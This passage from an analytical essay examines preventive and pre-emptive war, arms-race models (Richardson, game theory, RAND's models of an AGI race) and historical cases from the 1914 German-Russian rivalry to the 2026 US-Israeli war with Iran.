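Other counts look higher because they measure something broader. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 and estimated that 29 per cent were pre-emptive or preventive. He counted a war as one or the other if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. The data did not record how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate the two kinds. His figure is compatible with Reiter's if most of these wars were preventive.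 *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, suggests that scholars undercount both kinds because they dislike saying that dictators acted out of fear or that democracies planned to start wars.

Political consequences also deter governments from striking first. In 1914 the German chancellor wanted Russia to seem responsible for the war, in the hope that Britain would stay neutral. Germany had to weigh any advantage of moving first against the risk of having to fight Britain too. In Schelling's game, that risk makes striking alone less attractive and so raises the threshold for striking first.

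There is even some evidence that powerful offensive forces can make leaders more careful. Fearon found that European wars were more frequent and, on average, bloodier between 1648 and 1789, when campaigns were long and indecisive, than between 1815 and 1914, when wars were shorter and more decisive. He suggests that rulers hesitated once defeat could mean losing their capital and their throne. But he calls the overall record mixed, because neighbours fight more often than distant states, as the usual theory predicts. His comparison of the two periods also concerns the power to conquer, not the advantage of moving first.

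Reiter's count is good evidence that fear of attack seldom starts wars on its own, but it comes from a period when military forces changed slowly. Uncertainty about an enemy's intentions also restrains a government less when a surprise attack would bring a larger advantage. A government that could not interpret what it was seeing might put the chance of attack at 25 per cent. It would wait if its threshold for striking first were 57 per cent, but strike if the threshold were 18 per cent.

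## Do build-ups provoke counter-build-ups, and do arms races end in war?

States often arm because a rival is arming, which gives the rival a reason to arm further. Whether the build-ups level off or keep growing depends on how strongly each side reacts and how much the cost restrains it, and faster production could change both. In one large set of disputes between major powers, those that followed an arms race turned into war about three times as often as the others, although nobody has shown that the arms races caused the difference.

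### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe the causes of that war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the equations for two states:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms. The first state's arms grow in reaction to its rival's arms (*k*) and because of its own grievances (*g*), and shrink because of the burden of the arms it already has (*a*). For the second state, the matching terms are *l*, *h* and *b*. The two levels settle only if the product of the burden terms, *ab*, is greater than the product of the reaction terms, *kl*.

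If both reactions are 0.2 a year, both restraints 0.3 and both grievances 1, each state's arms settle at 10. They would settle at 3.3 if neither state reacted to the other, so two-thirds of the weapons exist only because each state reacts to the other's. An arms race that levels off can still leave both states heavily armed and tempted to strike first.

Cheap production might weaken restraint, because the same weapons would take less money from other spending. If both restraints halve to 0.15, the product of the restraints falls below the product of the reactions, and both forces keep growing. Grievances speed up the growth at first, but in the long run each force doubles about every 14 years.

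Fast production would also strengthen the reactions. Ignoring restraint and grievances, a state with a reaction of 0.2 needs five years to build up from nothing to the level of a rival whose force stays constant. With a reaction of 2, it needs six months. If both states have a reaction of 2 and restraints stay at 0.15, their forces double in under five months. If one state's reaction stays at 0.2, the doubling time is about 17 months, so both forces still grow, but more slowly.

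Speed doesn't have this effect if restraint speeds up too. If we multiply every number in the first example by ten, the two states still settle at 10 each, but ten times sooner. The danger is that factories will speed up while restraint does not, which seems likely because restraint works mainly through yearly budgets, elections and arguments between ministries.

Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. If a third identical state joins the first example and all three react to one another, their forces double about every seven years instead of settling. A calculation that covers only the United States and China could therefore miss an arms race that includes Russia.

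Richardson wrote that his model described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". States in the model never foresee a rival's response, bargain or decide to attack. The equations can produce endless growth in arms, but they don't explain why that growth should end in war instead of bankruptcy.

In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), Richardson called this way of treating large groups a caricature. He also added a term for submissiveness, because states arm partly to intimidate their enemies. A state that can build ten times as fast as its neighbour might therefore win concessions from it rather than provoke a race.

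The evidence for the model is thin. Richardson thought it fitted the growth in military spending by the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. But spending could have followed the same path if arms industries had pushed up budgets at home, or if two states had both been responding to a third. Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations linking rivals' spending. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted the model better than that of most pairs of rivals between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have stopped holding at about the time both countries went nuclear.

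Automated factories might also break the pattern if they give arming increasing returns, meaning that each extra unit of effort yields more than the last. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that Richardson's approach fails in that case. A race may then settle at either a high or a low level of arms, and an arms control agreement could move both states to the lower one. Increasing returns also favour whichever state already leads, so weaker opponents may turn to other methods, such as terrorism.

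### What if governments think ahead?

Game theory starts from the opposite assumption, that each government anticipates what the other will do. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple example in which building nuclear weapons costs 1, and a state that builds them first can take 2 from its rival. If both build, neither can take anything. The payoffs for one state are:

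| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State does not build | 0 | −2 |
| State builds | 1 | −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and both end up worse off than if neither had built.

Now suppose a state with a monopoly can gain only 0.5, although its victim still loses 2. Building alone then brings a net loss of 0.5, so a state prefers not to build if its rival won't, but still prefers to build if its rival will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a rabbit alone. With these numbers, a state should build if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is building.

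In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by building even if it fully trusts its rival not to, so reassurance is not enough to prevent an arms race. The two sides need penalties or some other change in what they stand to gain. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the rival is not building may be enough.

Fast production could make states in a stag hunt either more or less willing to hold back. If a state that started late could quickly catch up, it might lose only 1.1 instead of 2 by being second, and it could hold off building until the chance that its rival was building reached 83 per cent. If a short lead were decisive and the state would lose 10 by being second, a chance of about 5 per cent would be enough to make it build. A government that expects to notice a rival's build-up quickly can therefore be much more trusting than one that expects to notice late.

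### RAND's models of a race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a similar pair of games for AI. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and it receives *A* while the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which accounts for dangers such as loss of control over the AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

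The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is a country's average gain from accelerating alone, which is the improvement in its odds multiplied by the advantage of being first. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, that gain is 20. The table shows one country's average payoff when the cost is below 20 and when it is above 20.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
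| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| The country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. When it is 30, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, and both can hold to the baseline if each expects the other to. But if its rival accelerates, a country bears the cost of 30 anyway, so it does better by accelerating too. With these numbers, a country does better by accelerating if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification as well as a shared understanding of the danger.

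This result depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no risk. If the loss were 30 with one country accelerating and 55 with both, a country facing a racing rival would get 5 by joining in and 10 by holding back, so it would hold back. The model also assumes that the countries agree on the size of the danger. If one put the loss at 10 and the other put it at 30, the first would accelerate whatever the other did, and the second would follow if it expected the first to do so.

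In a longer version of the game, the countries invest round after round, and each round has a probability *p* of ending without AGI. Let *C* be what a country earns in such a round if both stay at the baseline, and *F* what it earns if it alone accelerates. If each country has to keep to one pace until AGI arrives, both can hold to the baseline when

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

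With the same numbers and a cost of 10, the second bracket equals 10. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, the baseline must yield more than 10 extra per round to make restraint worthwhile. If the chance is one in ten, it needs to yield only about 1.1 extra. Restraint is therefore harder when governments think AGI is close.

Countries that can change pace can also threaten to accelerate permanently if their rival accelerates once. The threat can work if the race is likely to last many rounds and both countries do better while it lasts by staying at the baseline than by both accelerating. Each also needs to be able to detect when the other accelerates.

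Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version of the model, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. It becomes possible for the two countries to cooperate by supporting nonproliferation once shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, have built up enough.

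Repeated play can support restraint in the first model but increases rivalry in the second, so the results depend heavily on the structure and payoffs that the modeller chooses. Both models are also an imperfect guide to weapons races. Abraham and colleagues assume that the race ends when one country gets AGI, but a state that falls behind in missiles or drones can usually try to catch up the next year. This difference shrinks if a temporary lead lets the leader disarm its rival.

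### Build-ups that might prevent war

Intriligator and Brito argued in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984) that a nuclear build-up can make war less likely. Schelling's calculations showed that large missile forces are harder to disarm than small ones, so an arms race can move two states from danger to mutual deterrence, and disarmament can reverse this.

Suppose again that a state needs 100 surviving missiles and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If both sides have 150, an all-out attack leaves the victim with 75, which is too few. If both have 400, it leaves 200. But if one side reaches 400 while the other still has 150, an all-out attack by the larger side leaves the other with only about 25.

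The result therefore depends on whether the two forces grow together. A fast build-up shortens the time that both states spend at dangerously low numbers, but it also means that a short delay can leave one state far behind the other. States that already have secure nuclear forces gain much less from further growth, because they are already past those low numbers.

*Arms Races and War Initiation*, a 1986 critique of Intriligator and Brito, argued that their results depended on questionable assumptions about what would start or deter a nuclear attack and about nuclear war itself. Under most of its alternative models, arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. It also argued that disarming to moderate levels would not make war more likely and might make it less likely, but accepted that almost complete disarmament would be dangerous if a state's security came from its ability to retaliate.

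In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), Schelling argued that the stability of a disarmed world would depend on how a race to rearm was likely to go. Each government would want to start rearming at the first sign of trouble if a small head start could decide the race, but could safely wait if a late starter could still catch up in time.

Early detection becomes more valuable as weapons production gets faster. Suppose two disarmed states each need 60 days to make usable weapons and 20 days to notice that the other has started. The late starter finishes 20 days behind, but it has 40 days' warning before its rival's first weapons are ready. If AI cuts production to 10 days, the late starter still finishes 20 days behind, but it learns of the weapons 10 days after they are ready. Inspectors who could detect the work within two days would give it at least eight days' warning and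 cut its rival's lead to two days or less.

### How often have arms races ended in war?

The most famous arms races suggest different answers about whether such races cause war. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* says that Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, thought the arms race had made war inevitable. The article itself blames the Second World War on the failure of France, Britain and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

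Richardson counted only three great arms races up to 1951. Two had ended in war, and the third, between the Cold War blocs, was still going on. He thought three cases were too few for reliable statistics. In *Arms and Insecurity*, he noted that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, although they may have missed some.

Later researchers got larger samples by studying disputes in which states threatened or used force. They compared the disputes that followed an arms race with those that did not. Michael Wallace began this work in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). For each pair of major powers in a dispute, he multiplied the two sides' smoothed growth rates of military spending, intending the product to be high only if both had been arming rapidly.

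His striking results had serious problems. Critics could not reproduce his measure, which could apparently also register a build-up by one side alone. He had also split the two world wars into many pairs of countries, counted each pair as a separate case, and drawn most of his evidence from them. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983. He counted an arms race only if both sides' spending had grown by at least 8 per cent a year over the previous three years, and he found no clear link with war.

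In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample tried to settle the argument by testing different measures of arms races on different sets of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant whichever she used, and removing the contested world war cases changed little. The last row below gives one of her tests, which used Diehl's measure on disputes between major powers.

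| Study | Disputes | War after an arms race | War without an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The difference in Diehl's row could easily be due to chance, but the one in Sample's almost certainly is not. Even so, about three-quarters of the disputes in Sample's data that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. She also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. A study that stops at the end of a dispute can therefore make an arms race look safer than it was.

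Another weakness of all three studies is that they include only states already in a dispute, so they would miss an arms race that frightened two governments into avoiding confrontations altogether. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addressed this by looking at arms races throughout periods of rivalry. It found that rivals in an arms race were more likely both to get into disputes and to go to war, which is evidence against the idea that arms races generally deter.

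A newer set of 2,324 confrontations between rivals shows a similar pattern. War followed in 21 per cent of the 95 cases with a mutual build-up and in 8 per cent of the rest, although the measure of build-ups is still provisional. Major powers may not be typical. Sample (2002) pointed out in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* that nearly all the earlier research had covered only major powers, and extended the tests to minor states. The evidence on major powers is more relevant to a rivalry between the United States and China, but much of it predates nuclear weapons, and some later findings suggest that these weapons may weaken the link between build-ups and war.

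None of these studies covers build-ups anywhere near as fast as automated production might allow. Growth of 8 per cent a year, the threshold in Diehl's measure, doubles spending in nine years. Richardson thought accelerating races were the dangerous ones, but later researchers have mostly measured yearly growth without checking whether it was speeding up.

Spending may also become a poor measure of arms build-ups. If AI made weapons ten times cheaper, a state could buy ten times as many without raising its budget, and a study based on spending would record no arms race.

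### Do races and wars share a cause?

Even a reliable link between arms races and war need not mean that arms races cause war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. A bitter territorial dispute may lead two states to arm and later to fight. A government may also arm because it has already decided on war.

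An invented example shows how strongly arms races could be correlated with war without causing it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 disputes are over territory, and that 30 per cent of those end in war, compared with 5 per cent of the other 800, whether or not the states have been racing. Suppose also that an arms race comes before 75 per cent of the territorial disputes but only 5 per cent of the others. War would then follow about 25 per cent of the disputes with a race and 7 per cent of those without one, which is close to the pattern in Sample's test.

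*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* argues that a simple sense of threat can't explain arms races, because they are so wasteful that states should prefer to settle their disagreements first. It treats a race as a costly way for uncertain rivals to reveal information. Its tests support the expectation that races are most likely when important issues are at stake. States are also most likely to fight over those issues.

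Whether limits on weapons production would help prevent war depends on why arms races and wars occur together. If weapons themselves make war more likely, limits should help even when the quarrel between the states remains. If the quarrel causes both the build-up and the war, limits would do little unless governments also dealt with the quarrel. If a state is arming for a war it has already chosen, limits that it can secretly evade could leave its victim worse off.

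AI could also make an arms race a weaker sign of a serious dispute. In the past, arming quickly was expensive, so governments seldom did it without a serious quarrel. If AI makes it cheap, states with milder disagreements may race too, and a smaller share of races might end in war than in Sample's data. But a cheap race could still shift power fast enough to cause the kind of preventive war that the bargaining model predicts.

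Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tested that prediction more directly in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). A successful preventive war stops the shift in power that the attacker feared, so data on how power actually changed can miss these cases. Bell and Johnson instead estimated the shifts that states could have expected, and found that preventive war was more likely when the expected shift was larger. This supports the idea that the prospect of rapid arming can be dangerous. But their study, like the others, covers a period when military power seldom changed as quickly as automated factories might allow.

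## What happened when states armed quickly in the past?

Leaders who attacked a fast-arming rival usually told each other beforehand that time was against them, but leaders who held back often said the same. The cases differ more in whether the threatened state could build its own response and in how much its leaders expected to lose in a war.

### Germany and Russia, 1914

After losing to Japan in 1905, Russia could not threaten central Europe for several years. Good harvests from 1909 raised the government's revenue, and it spent much of the money on rearmament. Stevenson (2016) suggests in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* that the land arms race began in 1910, when Russia reorganised its army to mobilise faster. In December 1913 Russia and France agreed on new railways that would bring Russian divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. On 7 July 1914 the Russian parliament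 gave final approval to the Great Programme, which would add nearly half a million men and more artillery over about four years.

Military spending by the six great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913. Equipment probably took less than a quarter of the continental army budgets, because the powers competed mainly by training more men and getting them to the front sooner.

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that he thought war was inevitable, and "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait eighteen months for the navy. According to the notes of the meeting in German History in Documents and Images' *The War Council, December 1912*, Moltke replied that the navy would still not be ready by then and the army's position would be worse, because Germany's opponents had more money for arms. The foreign minister, Gottlieb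 von Jagow, later recalled that Moltke told him in early summer 1914 that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war (quoted in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*).

In his briefings, Moltke also gave reasons for thinking 1914 a good year for war. France had just lengthened military service, so two-thirds of its soldiers were new conscripts, and it lacked heavy artillery and a good modern rifle. By 1916 the French reforms would be working. Germany could not easily pay for another army expansion, because it had funded the 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax that passed only with Socialist votes.

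In July 1914 Germany's war minister advised that the army was ready, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) pressed the chancellor on 29 July to mobilise against Russia, accepting that France would probably join the war.

In the bargaining model, a rising state should make concessions to buy time, but France and Russia became less willing to concede as they armed. Russia had accepted Austria's annexation of Bosnia in 1909 largely because its army could not fight. By 1914, the build-up had made both governments feel strong enough to risk war rather than give way. It had also made Germany more willing to attack.

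Stevenson concludes that the arms race was necessary for the First World War and helps explain its timing, but isn't enough to explain the war. He finds no conclusive evidence that German leaders armed to start a general war, although they considered the option from at least 1912. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, notes that some officers wanted "war for war's sake". Russia's arms programme may have helped these officers argue for war more than it made them want one. An article in Military Strategy Magazine disputes that the arms race drove Germany's decisions at all, and treats the race as a product of the great powers' strategies.

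Two earlier land arms races are useful comparisons. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, Moltke's uncle, who then held the same post, thought it better to fight at once than to let France add men and modernise its weapons. The French war minister also thought the moment favourable, partly because he feared that parliament would soon cut the army. He was badly wrong, and the Germans had a two-to-one advantage in the opening battles. Between 1887 and 1893, the continental powers also passed a series of army bills amid diplomatic tension and re-equipped their infantry with repeating rifles. Stevenson finds that this race shared features with the other two, but it ended in a fairly stable balance, with the powers more heavily armed than before.

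### Britain and the German fleet

In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that British yards had built in little more than a year. It outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own, which made much of Britain's naval lead less valuable. Germany planned to build three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* reports that Tirpitz secretly aimed for a fleet of 60 battleships by 1920.

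British ministers could see the ships but were unsure how fast Germany was ordering and building them. In March 1909 the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 ships of the new type, called dreadnoughts, by spring 1912. Germany had nine by that date, but the scare had already led Britain to order eight in a single year, when some ministers had wanted only four. In August 1914 Britain had 20 dreadnought battleships in service and Germany had 13.

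Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested destroying the German fleet in harbour before it grew too large. King Edward VII told him he must be mad, and no cabinet took up the idea. Britain could outbuild Germany instead, because it had more shipyards and no large army to pay for. Germany gave up the race in the winter of 1911–12, when it moved its spending priority from battleships to the army.

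Britain and Germany still went to war in 1914, though not to stop a naval build-up. The naval race had done lasting damage to their relations, and Stevenson considers it a major reason why the British government and public accepted war with Germany. He adds that German leaders may have been more willing to risk war before the ratio of ships moved further against them.

### Japan and the Two-Ocean Navy

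Germany had fallen behind Britain in naval strength because it could not afford to keep up. In 1940, Japan faced a much wider gap with the United States. After the fall of France, Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which President Roosevelt signed on 19 July. The act authorised about 70 per cent more tonnage for the US fleet, including 18 aircraft carriers and seven battleships.

The Japanese navy's staff could work out roughly when the new American ships would arrive. They estimated that their fleet would be about 70 per cent as strong as the American one at the end of 1941, 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. In their war plans, they treated roughly 70 per cent as the minimum for a decent chance of victory.

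*Japan's Decision for War* (1967), Nobutaka Ike's translation of the policy conference records, shows that Japanese leaders worried that waiting would weaken their country. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, said in September 1941 that Japan was getting weaker while its enemy was getting stronger. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, feared that Japan would be a third-class nation in two or three years if it just sat tight. A month later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

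American production exceeded anything the Japanese navy had planned for. The number of aircraft each country built, in round figures, shows how much capacity American industry had in reserve:

| Year | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 12,800 | 4,800 |
| 1941 | 26,300 | 5,100 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 8,900 |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 16,700 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 28,200 |

Between 1940 and 1943, American aircraft output doubled about every 13 months, which is close to some estimates of the doubling time for an automated economy. Output then nearly levelled off. Ships took longer to build. The first of the new *Essex*-class carriers entered service on the last day of 1942, and 16 more followed before Japan surrendered.

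Historians disagree about how much the Navy Act mattered. Japan learned of the law in 1940 but attacked only after the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil in the summer of 1941, in response to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and its stocks would last perhaps two years. The embargo probably influenced the date of the attack more than the Act did, while the naval programme made waiting look hopeless even if Japan could find oil elsewhere. Washington also demanded that Japan withdraw its troops from China, which Tojo's government thought it could not accept.

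Japan could not destroy the American shipyards. Its leaders hoped instead to seize a ring of territory, inflict heavy losses on any attempt to retake it, and persuade the Americans to settle. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could promise success for only six months to a year. The decision to go to war is hard to justify with a model that compares the likely results of war and peace. Tojo's government went ahead because it found the peace on offer intolerable and underestimated American willingness to fight.

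### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1949–1954

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Later estimates put its arsenal at about 5 weapons in 1950 and 150 in 1954, a doubling roughly every ten months. The American arsenal grew from about 300 to 1,700 over the same four years. The American advantage fell from about 60 to 1 to about 11 to 1, although the gap in absolute numbers grew about fivefold.

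American officials discussed striking first. NSC 68, a policy paper sent to President Truman in April 1950, predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, which might be enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. NSC 68 rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant. It also argued that bombing would probably not make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet armies would likely respond by overrunning much of Europe and Asia. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech calling for a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech, and soon afterwards the Air Force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites in a week.

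The idea of preventive war came back after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953. That September, Eisenhower wrote to Dulles, weighing a permanent arms burden against starting a war. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became real. Eisenhower told reporters that August that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and at the end of the year his administration formally ruled it out in its main policy paper.

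The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that worry about the shifting nuclear balance was much deeper in the U.S. government than earlier histories had recognized. Scholars still dispute whether moral or practical objections did more to keep Truman and Eisenhower from attacking the Soviet Union first, but the practical ones were strong. American bombers might have missed some Soviet weapons, and the United States could instead respond to the danger by arming, which it did on a huge scale once the Korean War began.

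### China's first bomb and its present build-up

US officials looked more closely at a limited attack in 1963 and 1964, when China was about to test its first nuclear weapon. President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The Joint Chiefs drew up options that included air strikes, and other officials considered sabotage and a raid by forces from Taiwan. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed these discussions from declassified papers in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

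A State Department study in 1964 argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change little, since the United States could still devastate China in return. An attack might miss important sites and would delay the programme by only a few years. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers told him they preferred to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. Analysts had expected a plutonium weapon, but China used uranium from a plant that they thought was not yet producing enough, so a strike based on their assessment could well have failed. Historians still argue over how close Kennedy came to ordering a strike.

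For decades China kept a small nuclear force. The Pentagon estimated its warhead stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 by mid-2024, which means it doubled about every two and a half years. In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in northern China. The head of US Strategic Command called the expansion a strategic breakout.

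The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though its December 2025 report said production had slowed. China's silos are easy to see, but outsiders can't tell how many hold missiles. Analysts disagree about the purpose of the build-up. China may be protecting its ability to retaliate as American weapons and missile defences improve, or it may want more leverage in a crisis over Taiwan. The same silos would serve both aims. The United States has responded by modernising its own forces and debating whether to deploy more warheads. Attacking China's nuclear programme would be far riskier now than in 1964, because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

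### Iran, 2026

Iran's missile build-up is relevant here because an American secretary of state publicly gave Iran's rate of production as a reason for war, though AI did not drive the build-up. *Always Be Casting* (Parkin) attributes much of the recent growth in capacity to new production lines at one plant, where construction began in 2024. Foreign supplies also mattered, and *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) describes a network of front companies that buys chemicals, carbon fibre, sensors and machine tools abroad.

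Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined in by bombing nuclear sites. According to Alma Center's *Iran* (2026), the Israeli army estimated that Iran had roughly 3,000 ballistic missiles before that war and had rebuilt its stock to about 2,500 by February 2026. The second figure may cover only missiles able to reach Israel. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

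Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained the timing on 2 March. He said Iran was making over 100 missiles a month by some estimates, against "the six or seven interceptors that can be built a month" (VOA's *Protecting the World from Iran's Ballistic Missile Threat* (2026)). Within 12 to 18 months, he said, Iran could reach "immunity", with so many missiles and drones that nobody could risk attacking its nuclear programme (*Marco Rubio on Capitol Hill* (2026)). This is an argument for preventive war. Rubio also made a pre-emptive case, saying that Washington knew Israel was going to strike and expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, so more Americans would have died if it had waited.

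#### Were the figures right?

Rubio's missile figure is plausible but towards the high end. In June 2025 an American intelligence official put production at 50 a month, while Israeli estimates went as high as about 240. Parkin, who worked from satellite images, thinks the Israelis were estimating what Iran's plants could make once the newest lines were running, which he puts at 136 to 217 a month. The American official was probably estimating actual output. By early 2026 Israeli officials spoke of about 100 a month and at least 5,000 missiles by the end of 2027 (Ynet's *Israel racing to curb Iran missile surge*). The Alma Center, an Israeli research group, says only that Iran made "dozens" a month between the two wars.

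Rubio's figure for American interceptor production was too low. In CSIS's *Epic Fury* (2026), a think-tank discussion, the missile-defence specialist Tom Karako guessed that Rubio was counting only THAAD. The United States also makes 183 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors a year, or about 15 a month, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). Karako still found Rubio's argument compelling, because Iran was outbuilding American defences by a wide margin even with Patriots counted. He called the attack a preventive war that made military sense.

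Rubio's claim of "immunity" is harder to defend. At 100 missiles a month, Iran would have added 1,200 to 1,800 over the 12 to 18 months he gave, for a total of about 3,700 to 4,300. Israel attacked in June 2025, when Iran had about 3,000. A stock about 25 to 40 percent larger would have let Iran do more damage in retaliation for another attack, particularly as the defenders had used up many interceptors in 2025, but Rubio gave no reason to think it would have made an attack impossible.

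#### Was the threat imminent?

Rubio said there "absolutely was an imminent threat", but it depended on an attack that an American ally was about to make. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House offers shifting rationales for war with Iran* reports that officials with access to the intelligence saw no sign of sudden progress in Iran's missile or nuclear programmes. Over the previous two years, Iran had fired its missiles in response to attacks, not pre-emptively. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said there had been a threat to Israel but no imminent one to the United States. Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, objected that having weapons is not the same as being about to use them.

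US intelligence chiefs differed in public over the threat from Iran. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that only the president could decide what counted as an imminent threat, a day after the head of the counter-terrorism centre had resigned over the war (Watkins (2026), in *US intelligence agencies 'not responsible for saying if Iran was an imminent threat'*). The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called the threat "immediate" and cited the missile build-up among his reasons, according to ABC News (2026).

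Officials gave several other reasons for the war. President Trump at first called on Iranians to overthrow their government, then stressed missiles that might "soon" reach the United States. The Defense Intelligence Agency, however, had estimated that Iran could have such a missile by 2035 if it chose to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran's conventional weapons were shielding its path to a nuclear bomb. At the CSIS event, Heather Williams found the nuclear justification puzzling, since the administration had said that it destroyed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 and satellite images showed little rebuilding. Small Wars Journal's *Rubio on Objectives in Iran* (2026) records that by 30 March Rubio was listing four objectives: destroying Iran's air force, its navy and its missile factories, and severely reducing its ability to launch missiles.

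Iran's weakness may have mattered as much as its growing arsenal. Israel had crippled Iran's air defences and its allies in Gaza and Lebanon, and the regime faced protests and an economic crisis. A former American intelligence official told the Inquirer that in a year the regime might have stabilised and built more missiles, which made that moment "the sweet spot". In the bargaining model, too, a temporary advantage is a reason not to wait.

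#### What the war did to both arsenals

In April Hegseth said that the bombing had completely destroyed Iran's defence industry. By November, Croucher reports, American officials thought with low confidence that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, and a Western official said it was making up to 50 more a month, about half the pre-war rate.

Iran can assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from parts it made before the war, but Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, warns against taking that as recovery. The strikes of 2024 to 2026 hit more than 40 sites in the ballistic missile industry alone, and Iran needs to rebuild its plants to replace the prewar parts or develop better weapons. The Jerusalem Post reported in August that Iran was recovering faster than Israel had expected. If Iran resumed making 100 to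 300 missiles a month, its missile stock could return to its June 2025 level by early to mid-2027.

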